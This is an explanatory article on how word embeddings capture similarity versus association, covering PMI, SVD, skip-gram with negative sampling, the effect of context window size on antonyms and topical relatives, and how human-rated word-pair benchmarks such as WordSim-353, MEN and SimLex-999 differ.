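# Similarity and association in word embeddings, and how context settings change which one they capture

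## What similarity and association mean, and how word vectors are made

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. A program computes the vector from the contexts in which the word occurs in a large body of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that are close together. Engineers use this closeness to measure how near two words are in meaning.

The vectors for *hot* and *cold* usually lie close together, even though the words are opposites. The vectors for *coffee* and *cup* also tend to be close, although a drink and a piece of crockery have almost no properties in common. A program that swaps words for synonyms will make bad mistakes with both pairs, but a program that sorts documents by subject will benefit from treating them as close. Whether the closeness is an error therefore depends on which relation between words the user wants to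 measure, so these relations need separate names.

### The relations between words

Similarity is likeness of meaning or kind. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) gives *cup* and *mug* as an example, and treats synonyms as strongly similar. Association is any connection between words in use or between the things they refer to. *Car* and *petrol* are associated because cars run on petrol, which is also why the two words appear together. *Petrol* is a topical relative of *car*, meaning a word that shares its subject without being similar to it. *Coffee* and *cup* are also topical relatives.

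Co-hyponyms are words for members of the same category, such as *cat* and *dog*, or *Florida* and *Texas*. They are similar, though less so than synonyms. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010), a survey of vector models of meaning, describes this similarity as based on a shared hypernym, a word for the wider category. For example, *car* and *bicycle* share the hypernym *vehicle*.

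Antonyms, words of opposite meaning, are harder to classify. Most pairs lie on one scale, as *hot* and *cold* do on the scale of temperature. Turney and Pantel concede that people do not usually think of antonyms as similar, but argue that they share many attributes. For example, *loud* and *quiet* are both kinds of sound, and *black* and *white* are both kinds of colour. By this reasoning, *hot* and *cold* share nearly all their attributes and differ in one. For someone who wants a substitute for *hot*, that one difference matters more than everything they share. The two views do not really contradict each other, but the closeness of *hot* and *cold* is a fault only when words are judged as substitutes.

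Similarity and association also overlap. *Car* and *bike* are similar because both have wheels and carry people, and they are associated because they are used on the same roads and often appear in the same sentence. Turney and Pantel give examples of all four combinations. *Doctor* and *nurse* are both similar and associated, *horse* and *platypus* are only similar, *cradle* and *baby* are only associated, and *calculus* and *candy* are neither. Pairs that are similar but not associated take some effort to find. Hill and colleagues suggest pairing a common word with a rare synonym, such as *camel* and *dromedary*.

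The same researchers estimated the overlap between the two. They measured association with a database in which people had written down the first related word that came to mind. They measured similarity by the distance between words in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds, converted to a score from 0 to 1. The two measures ranked the associated pairs in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.65. But over 10% of the pairs scored below 0.25 for similarity, including *refrigerator* and *food*, *lung* and *disease*, and *wiggle* and *giggle*, which are connected mainly by sound. An embedding that captured only association would therefore rank many similar pairs correctly, and a test has to include pairs like *refrigerator* and *food* to detect this.

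Researchers often refer to association as relatedness, topical similarity or domain similarity, and to similarity as functional similarity. Melamud, McClosky and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings*, contrast the functional similarity of *lion* and *cat* with the topical similarity of *lion* and *zoo*. These terms do not match perfectly. Some linguists call two words related if any relation of meaning holds between them, so the term covers synonyms and antonyms as well as topically related words. Turney (2013), in *Domain and Function*, uses function to mean the role a thing plays within its field. *Carpenter* and *mason* share a function (artisan), while *carpenter* and *wood* share a domain, which roughly fits the usual division. But *traffic* and *water* also have similar functions in Turney's sense, because one flows along a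 street and the other along a riverbed, and few people would call those two words similar in meaning.

### From text to weighted counts

The oldest way to make word vectors is by counting, and the first step is to turn running text into pairs of a word and a context. *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) uses the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". With a context window of two words on each side, the target word *discovers* has four contexts: *Australian*, *scientist*, *star* and *with*. The program records each as a pair, such as (*discovers*, *Australian*), then moves to the next word. The window excludes *telescope*, the instrument of the discovery, because it is three words away, but includes *Australian* just because it is nearby.

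The second step collects the pairs into a matrix. Each row stands for a word $w$, each column for a context $c$, and each cell holds $\#(w,c)$, the number of times the pair occurred. The row is already a vector for the word, but a poor one, because nearly every English noun occurs often beside *the*, so the largest numbers in the row are the least informative about the word.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares the count with the count that chance would produce:

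$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

Here $D$ is the collection of all observed pairs, $|D|$ is the number of pairs, $\#(w)$ is the number that contain the word, and $\#(c)$ is the number that contain the context. Suppose a small corpus gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 have *coffee* as the word and 2,000 have *drink* as the context. We would expect 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs of *coffee* with *drink* by chance. If the corpus has 40, the ratio of observed to expected pairs is 20, and the PMI is about 3 with natural logarithms. If *the* is the context in 60,000 pairs, we would expect 60 pairs with *coffee* by chance. If the corpus has exactly 60, the PMI is zero, even though *coffee* occurs with *the* more often than with *drink*.

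PMI still has two problems. The first is that most pairs never occur, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The usual remedy is positive PMI (PPMI), which replaces every negative value with zero. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, support this with the intuition that people readily think of *snow* as going with *Canada*, but hardly ever think of *desert* as not going with it. The second problem is that PMI favours rare events. A context that occurs only once in the corpus, next to $w$, gets a very high score. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, reduce this bias by raising the context counts to the power 0.75 before they compute the chance level, which makes rare contexts look less rare and so lowers their scores.

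### Compression and comparison

A matrix of this kind is enormous. In the experiments on matrix factorization, Levy and Goldberg used English Wikipedia and ignored words with fewer than 100 occurrences, which still left 189,533 words and as many contexts, or about 36 billion cells. Singular value decomposition (SVD) compresses the matrix. It writes the matrix $M$ as a product of three others,

$$M=U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

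where the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are at right angles to one another and have length 1, and $\Sigma$ is zero except for its diagonal, which holds the so-called singular values in descending order. A large singular value marks a direction along which the rows of the matrix vary a lot. If one keeps the $d$ largest values and the matching columns, the product $U_d\Sigma_d V_d^{\top}$ is the best approximation to $M$ that $d$ dimensions allow, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. Each row of $U_d\Sigma_d$ then serves as the vector of a word, with a few hundred numbers in place of 189,533. Turney and Pantel list several accounts of why the compressed vectors often work better than the full rows. One is that the discarded directions hold mostly noise. Another is that compression fills in some of the zeros, and so makes up for text that the corpus happens to lack.

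Whatever the source of the vectors, the usual measure of their closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the vectors' lengths matters because a frequent word has a longer count vector than a rare one, even if the two are synonyms. Words with opposite meanings don't necessarily have a cosine of −1. If *hot* and *cold* appear in much the same contexts, their cosine is high. The cosine of two rows of PPMI values is never negative, because the rows contain no negative numbers.

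### Vectors from prediction

Since 2013 most users have taken their vectors from programs that learn by prediction. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced two such methods, which their software word2vec made popular. Skip-gram learns vectors that help predict the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) predicts the middle word from the average of the vectors around it.

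A full prediction over a vocabulary of perhaps a million words is slow. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues replaced it with an easier task, to tell observed word-context pairs from random ones. The result is skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS). Training looks for the vectors that maximise

$$\ell=\sum_{(w,c)\in D}\Big(\log\sigma(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c})+k\cdot\mathbb{E}_{c_N\sim P_D}\big[\log\sigma(-\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}_N)\big]\Big)$$

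The sum runs over every observed pair in $D$, including repetitions. The word has vector $\vec{w}$ and the context has vector $\vec{c}$, each with $d$ numbers. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, here the probability that the pair came from the text. For each observed pair, the program draws $k$ random contexts, called negative samples. It draws each random context $c_N$, with vector $\vec{c}_N$, from the distribution $P_D$ (roughly, the frequency of each context in the corpus), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these draws. The first term is larger when the product $\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}$ is large for pairs from the text, and the second is larger when the product is small for random pairs.

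Without the second term, the task would be trivial. Goldberg and Levy (2014) point out in *word2vec Explained* that the program could give every word and every context the same vector, long enough to make each product about 40, and every pair would then count as real with a probability of almost 1. They also suggest a reason why each word has two vectors, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a context. The word *dog* seldom occurs near another *dog*, so the product of its two vectors should be low, but if *dog* had only one vector, its product with itself could not be negative.

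SGNS looks quite unlike the counting method, and it was something of a surprise that the two rest on the same quantity. Levy and Goldberg showed this in a few steps. They gathered all the terms of the objective that involve one particular word and context. The pair occurs $\#(w,c)$ times as a real pair, and one can expect it $k\cdot\#(w)\cdot\#(c)/|D|$ times as a random one. If the vectors are long enough for each product to take whatever value suits it best, then the derivative of these terms is zero exactly where $e^{\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}}$ equals the first number divided by the second. Taking logarithms gives

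$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

So SGNS in effect compresses a PMI matrix, shifted by a constant, without building the matrix. With a few hundred dimensions, the equation holds only approximately. The SGNS objective gives errors on frequent pairs more weight than errors on rare ones, whereas SVD weights errors in all cells equally.

GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts from counts again. It fits the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, plus a constant for each, to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count, giving less weight to rare pairs. When Levy and colleagues gave PPMI, SVD, SGNS and GloVe comparable settings, no method was consistently better. So what an embedding captures must depend a good deal on the counts that go into it.

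None of this fully explains why the vectors reflect meaning. The distributional hypothesis is that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, and the SGNS objective pulls words with shared contexts towards each other. Goldberg and Levy called that argument "very hand-wavy" and wrote that they "don't really know" the deeper reason.

### Settings and scores

An engineer who makes an embedding has several choices besides the method:

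- Window size, the number of words on each side that count as context. Melamud and colleagues trained vectors with windows of 1, 5 and 10.
- Type of context. The contexts can be neighbouring words, as above, or words with a grammatical link to the target, such as *star* as the object of *discovers*.
- Dimensionality, the length of the vector, commonly between 50 and 1,000.
- Weighting. This covers the step from counts to PMI or to logarithms, and also the value of a distant neighbour. In GloVe a word three places away counts as a third of an occurrence; word2vec with a window of five gives it three fifths.
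- Which vectors to compare. Most users keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away, but one can also add the two together for each word.

These choices still matter because people continue to use embeddings with one fixed vector per word where computing power is limited. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (*A New Pair of GloVes*, 2025) released new English vectors with a window of 10 and up to 300 dimensions. They trained one set on 11.9 billion words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia and newswire.

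The usual way to test an embedding against human judgement is to rank a list of word pairs twice, once by cosine and once by the average rating that people gave them, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This measures how well the rankings agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. The 300-dimensional vectors that Carlson and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and newswire reach 0.690 on MEN, a list that people rated for relatedness, and 0.338 on SimLex-999, which people rated for similarity. Hill and colleagues describe MEN as a list of concrete nouns, while SimLex-999 also has verbs, adjectives and abstract words, so the difference between relatedness and similarity may not account for the whole gap.

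## Why shared contexts bring antonyms and topical relatives together

Counting and prediction methods both start from pairs of a word and a neighbour, and both rely on the distributional hypothesis to connect those neighbours to meaning. The American linguist Zellig Harris gave the hypothesis its classic form in *Distributional Structure* (1954). A word's distribution is all the contexts in which it occurs. Harris wrote that if words A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, we will often find that the distributions of A and B also differ more. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) quotes the short version: "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

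### What Harris left open

Harris's claim is weaker than the one that word embeddings rely on. Harris qualified it with "often", and granted in the same paper that we cannot fully define a word's meaning from the words that occur with it. Harris also reasoned from meaning to distribution, as does the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics*, which says that similar meanings result in similar distributions. But a program that computes word vectors has only the distributions, so its users must infer similar meanings from similar contexts. That inference can fail, because two words may have similar contexts for some other reason.

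Goldberg's lecture slides, *word embeddings what, how and whither*, give a Hebrew example in which words share contexts because of grammar. Hebrew adjectives and verbs agree with the gender of a noun, so masculine and feminine nouns have different word forms around them. The nearest neighbours of the masculine word for *sweater* are the masculine words for *jacket*, *down*, *overall* and *turban*. The nearest neighbours of the feminine word for *shirt* are the feminine words for *suit*, *robe*, *dress* and *helmet*. A sweater is surely more similar to a shirt than to a turban, but grammatical gender, a reason Goldberg calls "completely arbitrary", gives the words for *sweater* and *shirt* different contexts and therefore different vectors.

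Harris also did not specify which contexts to count. The researchers Sahlgren surveys used windows ranging from three to a hundred words and seldom gave a theoretical reason for their choice. Others instead counted the documents in which a word occurs.

Harris also did not specify which differences of meaning show up in distribution, and this matters a lot for opposites. If we judge difference by whether one word can substitute for another, *cold* differs more from *hot* than *scalding* does, and Harris's rule predicts that its contexts will differ more too. If we count shared attributes, as Turney and Pantel do, *hot* and *cold* hardly differ, and the rule predicts that their contexts will be much the same. Because the rule allows both readings, Sahlgren's description of the distributional hypothesis as "a strong methodological claim with a weak semantic foundation" seems fair.

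### Words that occur together and words that replace each other

Sahlgren fills the gap with a distinction from Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist whose work led to structuralism. Saussure held that a word's place in a language comes only from its differences from the other words. French *mouton* and English *sheep* can refer to the same animal, but their places differ because English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat.

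Words in this system can be related in two ways. A syntagmatic relation holds between words that occur together in a text, such as *wolf* and *hungry* in "the wolf is hungry". A paradigmatic relation holds between words that can replace each other in the same place, such as *hungry* and *thirsty* in that sentence. Sahlgren uses this distinction to refine the distributional hypothesis, proposing that a model built from which words occur together contains syntagmatic relations, while a model built from which words share neighbours contains paradigmatic relations.

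Computational linguists often speak of first-order co-occurrence when words occur together and of second-order co-occurrence when they share neighbours. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017), a survey of similarity measures, matches these terms to the syntagmatic and paradigmatic relations, respectively. It also says that the main weakness of first-order measures is that they give a low score to two words that never occur together, however alike the words are.

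Cosine can measure either relation, depending on what the columns of the matrix represent. If each column is a document, the rows for two words overlap only where both words occur in the same document, so a high cosine means the words occur together. If each column is a neighbouring word, the rows overlap wherever both words have appeared near the same word, even if they did so in different books and never appear together.

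Sahlgren built a model of each kind from ten million words of school texts and looked up *knife* in both. When the columns were sections of about 150 words, the nearest neighbours included *cut*, *blade* and *spoon*, as well as *Noni* and *Nimuk*, the names of a boy and a dog from a story in which a knife is important. When the columns were nearby words, up to two on each side, the nearest neighbours included *hammer*, *shovel*, *pencil* and *spoon* again. They also included *hat*, so words that fill the same slot can still name quite different kinds of thing.

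*Spoon* is unusual in appearing on both lists. *The Word-Space Model* (Sahlgren 2006), the doctoral thesis behind that paper, makes a larger comparison, using the ten nearest neighbours of 13,383 words. A model with a window of one word on each side shared only 1.6% of its neighbours with the model of 150-word sections. Widening the window to 20 words on each side raised this to 10.5%. Two models that both recorded which words occur together, one within sections and the other within single sentences, shared 37%. A sentence in these texts has about 12 words, far fewer than the 40 in the wide window, so the size of the context cannot be the main reason for the difference. Whether the model compares words by the texts they occur in or by the words around them matters more. Sahlgren still regards the two relations as ends of a continuum, and the rise from 1.6% to 10.5% shows that widening the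 window moves a model some way along it.

### Two routes to closeness

SGNS and the windowed count matrix both compare words by their neighbours. They often place *coffee* and *cup* close together, because words that occur together also share neighbours. Under the refined hypothesis, both models should contain paradigmatic relations, so these two words should lie far apart because one can't replace the other.

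One can work out how many. In the phrase "a cup of strong coffee", somewhere in the middle of a text, *cup* and *coffee* are three positions apart. With a window of one word on each side they have no neighbour in common. With a window of five, each has ten neighbours, and six of these are the very same words on the page. With a window of ten, they share 16 of 20. In general, if two words are $d$ positions apart and the window takes in $L$ words on each side, with $d$ no greater than $L$, they share

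$$2L-d-1$$

of their $2L$ neighbours. The proportion approaches 1 as the window grows. So whenever a writer uses *coffee* and *cup* together, a program with a wide window adds almost the same list of neighbours to both rows. Wide windows also reach more of the words that belong to the subject, such as *drink* and *kitchen*, in passages where only one of the two nouns appears.

Antonyms can become close without appearing in the same text, because they fill the same slots. Sahlgren's example of a paradigmatic pair is *good* and *bad*, as in "good news" and "bad news". Opposites on one scale apply to the same things, so *hot* and *cold* both go with *water*, *weather* and *soup*, and they take the same adverbs, such as *very* and *too*. In the thesis, Sahlgren considers the sentence "he looked very alive". Replacing *alive* with *vital* keeps the meaning and replacing it with *dead* reverses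 it, but both words fit the slot. A count of neighbours records only that a word occurred in the slot, so it doesn't capture the reversal.

Antonyms also occur together, and some researchers think this matters more than whether they fit the same slots. In *Contexts of antonymous adjectives*, Charles and Miller (1989) had people sort contexts of adjectives. The participants could easily tell the contexts of direct antonyms apart, both with whole sentences and with phrases. Charles and Miller therefore argued that people learn to associate *hot* with *cold* because the two words appear in the same sentence relatively often, not because one can replace the other.

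Later counts supported the part about co-occurrence. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) recount in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* that Justeson and Katz (1991) provided evidence that antonymous adjectives occur in the same sentence more often than chance predicts, and that others have since observed the tendency in other parts of speech. Phrases such as "hot and cold", "from hot to cold" and "neither hot nor cold" produce it. People may put the words together because they are already opposites and make a good contrast. The direction of cause makes no difference to an embedding, since the neighbouring words in the text are the same either way.

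The sorting result is compatible with the claim that antonyms fill the same slots, because the two concern different amounts of context. Someone who reads "the ___ soup burned her tongue" knows that the missing word is *hot*. A window of one word includes only *the* and *soup*, which would suit *cold* just as well. A window of five also includes *burned* and *tongue*, which are more likely to appear near *hot*, but the program adds them to a row in which most of the other neighbours are about as likely to appear near either word. Counting therefore obscures most of the information in the text that separates antonyms.

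Sahlgren's thesis compares the two ties using 38 pairs of antonyms, such as *deep* and *shallow*, from a list by the psychologist James Deese. Sahlgren expected models that use whole text sections as contexts to find some of the pairs, because a passage about fish that mentions deep waters will probably mention shallow waters too. The best section model and the best context-window model each had the antonym as the nearest neighbour for 11 pairs. The antonym was among the ten nearest neighbours for 18 pairs with sections and 20 with windows, a difference that means little with so few pairs. Antonyms evidently come close together in both kinds of model, which is not true of *knife* and *hammer*, or of *knife* and *Noni*.

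Window size affects the two routes differently. The link between *coffee* and *cup* depends on a window wide enough to include both words. A wide window also brings *hot* and *cold* somewhat closer when they occur together, but the context they share is right beside each word, so even the narrowest window includes it.

### What SGNS takes from the text

The same is true of SGNS, not just the older counting methods. Levy and Goldberg proved that the ideal dot product of a word vector and a context vector in SGNS is $\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$, where $k$ is the number of negative samples. This expression depends on the text only through the number of times the pair occurs, the number of pairs that contain the word, the number that contain the context, and the total number of pairs. It has no term for how the word and the context are related. If *cold* appears near *hot* because a writer contrasted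 them, and *water* appears near *hot* because the water was hot, SGNS treats both as the same type of pair.

The ideal value also makes it possible to see what keeps the vectors of two words apart. Take two words $w_1$ and $w_2$, write down the equation for each with the same context, and subtract. The constant $\log k$, the number of pairs $|D|$ and the frequency of the context all cancel, which leaves

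$$(\vec{w}_1-\vec{w}_2)\cdot\vec{c}=\log\frac{\#(w_1,c)\,/\,\#(w_1)}{\#(w_2,c)\,/\,\#(w_2)}$$

The fraction compares this context's share of $w_1$'s contexts with its share of $w_2$'s. If the two shares are equal for every context, the right side is always zero, so the difference between the word vectors is orthogonal to every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, that difference must be zero, and the two words have the same vector. An antonym or topical relative that appeared in the same contexts as *hot*, in the same proportions, would therefore be indistinguishable from it.

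Real vectors follow this only roughly. The equation requires vectors with enough dimensions for every product to reach its ideal value, and a pair that never occurs makes the fraction zero or infinite.

Negative sampling also works against separating opposites, because a word drawn at random from a large vocabulary is almost never the opposite of the right one. In Goldberg's example, the phrase "a cow or heifer close to calving", the negative sample replaces *heifer* with *comet*. (Here the program draws a random word instead of a random context, but the principle is the same.) Training therefore includes many examples that help distinguish *hot* from *comet*, but almost none that help distinguish *hot* from *cold*. In the rare case where the program does draw *cold* as a negative sample for *water*, the same pair also appears many times in training as a real example.

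Compression can also bring together words that share few or no context words, if their context words themselves occur in similar contexts. *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019) gives *party* and *government* as a possible example. (The paper calls this second-order overlap, but it would be third-order in the numbering used above.) In a simulation with artificial data, SGNS and SVD were both sensitive to these indirect links, while plain PMI rows were not. The paper describes this sensitivity as a form of generalisation and a possible reason for the success of SGNS. It helps with synonyms that happen to have different neighbours in a small corpus. It should also bring topical relatives together, since their neighbours have neighbours in common too.

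### A worked example

The following table gives invented counts of how often five context words occur near *hot*, *cold*, *scalding* and *kettle*, first with a window of one word on each side and then with a window of five. The table uses raw counts instead of PMI to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Window | Word | water | weather | very | boil | pour | Cosine with *hot* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
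| 1 | hot | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | cold | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | scalding | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 1 | kettle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | hot | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | |
| 5 | cold | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | scalding | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | kettle | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.88 |

With a window of one, the dot product of *hot* and *cold* is 4 × 4 + 3 × 4 + 5 × 5 = 53. The two rows have lengths √50 and √57, so their cosine is 53 / (√50 × √57) = 0.99. *Scalding* is much nearer to *hot* in meaning, but its cosine with *hot* is only 0.86, partly because people do not speak of scalding weather. Even without the *weather* column, *scalding* would rise only to 0.95, while *cold* would rise to 1.00. A strong word like *scalding* is used more narrowly than *hot*, while the everyday opposite of *hot* is used in almost exactly the same way. For anyone who considers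 *cold* more different from *hot* than *scalding* is, this reverses the order that Harris's rule predicts.

*Kettle* and *hot* share only the context word *water* at this window, so their cosine is 0.17. The wider window covers much more of a sentence like "boil the kettle, pour the hot water on the tea", where *boil*, *pour* and *water* are all within five words of both *kettle* and *hot*. With enough sentences like this, the cosine reaches 0.88. The dot product of the two rows is now 139, of which *boil* and *pour* together contribute 78 and *water* contributes 56.

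Narrowing the window from five words to one therefore removes *kettle* but keeps the antonym. The similarity between *hot* and *cold* even rises from 0.88 to 0.99, because the wide window had picked up a real difference between them. *Boil* accounts for 6 of the 28 counts in the row of *hot* and 1 of the 21 in the row of *cold*. If these were all the contexts in the corpus, the logarithm of the ratio between those proportions would be about 1.5, the largest difference in any of the five columns. The *boil* column has the most to do with temperature, but it enters the calculation like any other. The *weather* column separates *hot* from *scalding* in the same way, although that difference is only one of usage.

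The table has no columns for *hot* and *cold* themselves. Suppose we add them, and the two words occur near each other twice but neither ever occurs near itself. The row for *hot* then has a 0 in the column *hot* and a 2 in the column *cold*, while the row for *cold* has the reverse. This mismatch lowers the cosine at the wider window slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85, so occurring together does not in itself make two rows alike. A phrase like "hot and cold water" makes the rows more alike because both words occur near *water*, and only if the window around *hot* reaches that far. Compression should reduce the mismatch, since the columns *hot* and *cold* are similar and a program with few dimensions cannot keep them fully separate.

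The invented numbers show how the mechanism works, but not how strong it is in real text. Sahlgren's antonym test found fewer antonyms with the narrowest window than with wider ones, so a wide window does not always favour the synonym as it does in this example. Experiments that change only the window are needed to measure how much it lowers the similarity scores of topical relatives in real text.

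### Whether a broad notion of similarity is enough

Sahlgren argues that criticizing simple distributional models for failing to distinguish synonyms from antonyms is valid only from a prescriptive point of view, which takes relations such as synonymy and antonymy as given and expects a model to reproduce them. Distributional methods are descriptive. They start from text, without a list of relations, and identify words that are used in similar ways. If these include both synonyms and antonyms, Sahlgren treats that as a finding about the language. Sahlgren adds that this broad notion of similarity is psychologically real, since people judge how similar two words are quickly, without asking for a definition, and largely agree with each other. The thesis goes further, remarking that in a sense "whatever the word-space model uncovers is the truth", because it is there in the data.

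Much of this is right. A cosine of 0.99 for *hot* and *cold* is not a computational error, and no one claimed that cosine would identify synonyms. The psychological argument is weaker, because people can agree about similarity without meaning the kind that the vectors capture. Even Turney and Pantel concede that the two kinds usually differ for antonyms.

Charles and Miller's result is a stronger objection to the defence because it also concerns usage. If people can sort the contexts of *hot* from those of *cold*, then the difference between the words is part of how people use them. A method that loses this difference describes usage incompletely, whatever dictionaries prescribe, even though its counts are accurate.

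*Computing Lexical Contrast*, by Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, lists machine translation, information retrieval and dialogue systems as fields that need a measure of how strongly words contrast. A translation program that treated *cold* as a near-equivalent of *hot* could turn the instruction "serve hot" into its opposite. A dialogue system that controls the heating could confuse *warmer* and *cooler* in the same way. In information retrieval, the harm depends on the search. Adding *cold* to a query that contains *hot* does little harm when someone wants pages about the temperature of bath water, and may even find more of them, but adding *lower* to a search for drugs that raise blood pressure could return drugs with the opposite effect.

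Mohammad and colleagues also point out that words can contrast without being opposites like *warm* and *cold*. *Tropical* and *freezing* contrast, for example, but existing dictionaries of opposites do not list such pairs. A program that checked one of these dictionaries before replacing a word would still make some of the same mistakes.

Goldberg traces the problem to the vagueness of the word "similar". *Dog* is similar in some way to *cat*, *poodle*, *animal*, *bark* and *leash*, and no single set of vectors can suit every task. Treating *China* like *Italy* and *June* like *February* helps a program find names and dates, but few people would want "John went to China in June" to count as similar to "Carl went to Italy in February". Goldberg advises deciding first which words should be close for the task, then designing the vectors accordingly, mainly through the choice of contexts. This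 approach is promising for separating *dog* from *leash*, because the two words appear near the same words more than they fill the same positions in a sentence. A narrower window does little to separate *hot* from *cold*, because the nearby words that remain are the ones opposites are most likely to share.

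## What human ratings of word pairs measure

Testing whether a change of window favours similarity requires a list of word pairs with human scores, and the best-known lists give high scores to different pairs. *Clothes* and *closet* score 8.00 out of 10 on WordSim-353 but 1.96 on SimLex-999, so vectors that place these two words close together will look accurate on the first list and inaccurate on the second. Most of the difference comes from the question the raters answered, and some from which pairs the researchers included.

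### WordSim-353 and its subsets

*The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002) describes two groups of raters with near-native English. Thirteen people rated 153 of the pairs, and 16 rated the other 200. They scored each pair from 0 for totally unrelated words to 10 for very closely related ones. The instructions called this number a "similarity score", so the raters had to work out for themselves whether to rate similarity or relatedness. They were explicitly told to consider antonyms "similar", because antonyms belong to the same domain or represent features of the same concept.

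Most raters seem to have judged association. *Coffee* and *cup* scored higher than *car* and *train*, even though a car and a train have far more in common. *Telephone* and *communication* scored about 7.5, and *Maradona* and *football* 8.62. A model scores higher on this test if it places *hot* near *cold*, or *coffee* near *cup*.

In *A Study on Similarity and Relatedness Using Distributional and WordNet-based Approaches*, Agirre, Alfonseca and colleagues (2009) tried to separate the two relations after the pairs had been rated. Three annotators sorted the pairs into similar, associated but not similar, and unrelated. The similarity subset contains the similar and unrelated pairs, and the relatedness subset contains the associated pairs and the same unrelated ones. According to a manual on RDocumentation, a site for users of the R programming language, the two subsets share 103 unrelated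 pairs, all with a score below 5.

The split did reveal a difference between two ways of counting contexts. One method treated all the words around a target, in order, as a single context. *Grin* and *smile* share such a context because both fill the gap in "never forget the ___ on his face when". The other method counted each nearby word separately, as in the tables of the previous section. The correlations with the human scores were as follows.

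| Context | Similarity subset | Relatedness subset |
|---|---|---|
| Whole string, in order | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Separate words | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Whole strings should favour words that can replace each other, so this pattern is expected. But the gap on the similarity subset is small for a list of this size, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap.

Hill and colleagues object that the similarity subset does not really test similarity. Its high-scoring pairs are nearly all associated as well as similar, like *coast* and *shore*, and its low-scoring pairs are neither. A model that captured only association would rank the first kind above the second and score well. It would rate *clothes* and *closet* too high, but pairs like that are all in the relatedness subset. The table fits this objection, since the method that counts separate words does better on the similarity subset than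 on the relatedness subset, where it would be expected to do better.

Requiring a high score on the similarity subset and a low score on the relatedness subset would rule out a model of pure association, as Hill and colleagues accept. But neither subset contains a strongly associated pair with a low rating, so a model would still never have to give an associated pair a low score. The ratings also come from the original raters, who were asked about relatedness.

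### Other early tests

MEN, a list of 3,000 word pairs, clearly measures relatedness. Raters saw two pairs at a time and chose the more related one, and a pair's score is the number of times it was chosen in 50 comparisons. The instructions referred only to relatedness and included both *car*-*automobile* and *wheels*-*car* as examples. A high score on MEN is therefore good evidence that vectors capture association, but not much evidence about whether they also capture similarity.

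Asking people to rate only similarity does not separate it from association if the word pairs are badly chosen. In 1965, Rubenstein and Goodenough asked people to rate 65 pairs for similarity of meaning and to ignore other connections. But the dissimilar pairs on their list are not associated either, so a model of association can still do well.

The TOEFL test consists of 80 synonym questions from an English examination for foreign students. Each question gives a word and four possible answers, one of which is a synonym. Hill and colleagues consider this a real test of similarity rather than association, because linguists wrote the questions to test synonymy, but it gives no information about pairs of medium or low similarity. A model only has to rank the synonym above three other words, so the difficulty depends on those three. If none of them is an antonym of the given word or related to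 it by topic, association is enough to find the answer.

### How Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999

For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues needed pairs that people associate strongly but would not call similar, so they took 900 pairs from the free-association database described earlier. All 900 are therefore associated to some degree, and they include synonyms, antonyms, co-hyponyms and part-whole pairs. To get pairs with no association, the researchers shuffled the words into new pairs, threw out any that were in the database, and kept 99 of the rest.

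The finished list has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs, and no pairs that mix parts of speech, such as *white* and *rabbit*. The words in each group range from concrete to abstract. MEN's words, by contrast, come from a collection of labelled images, which explains the dataset's bias towards things one can photograph.

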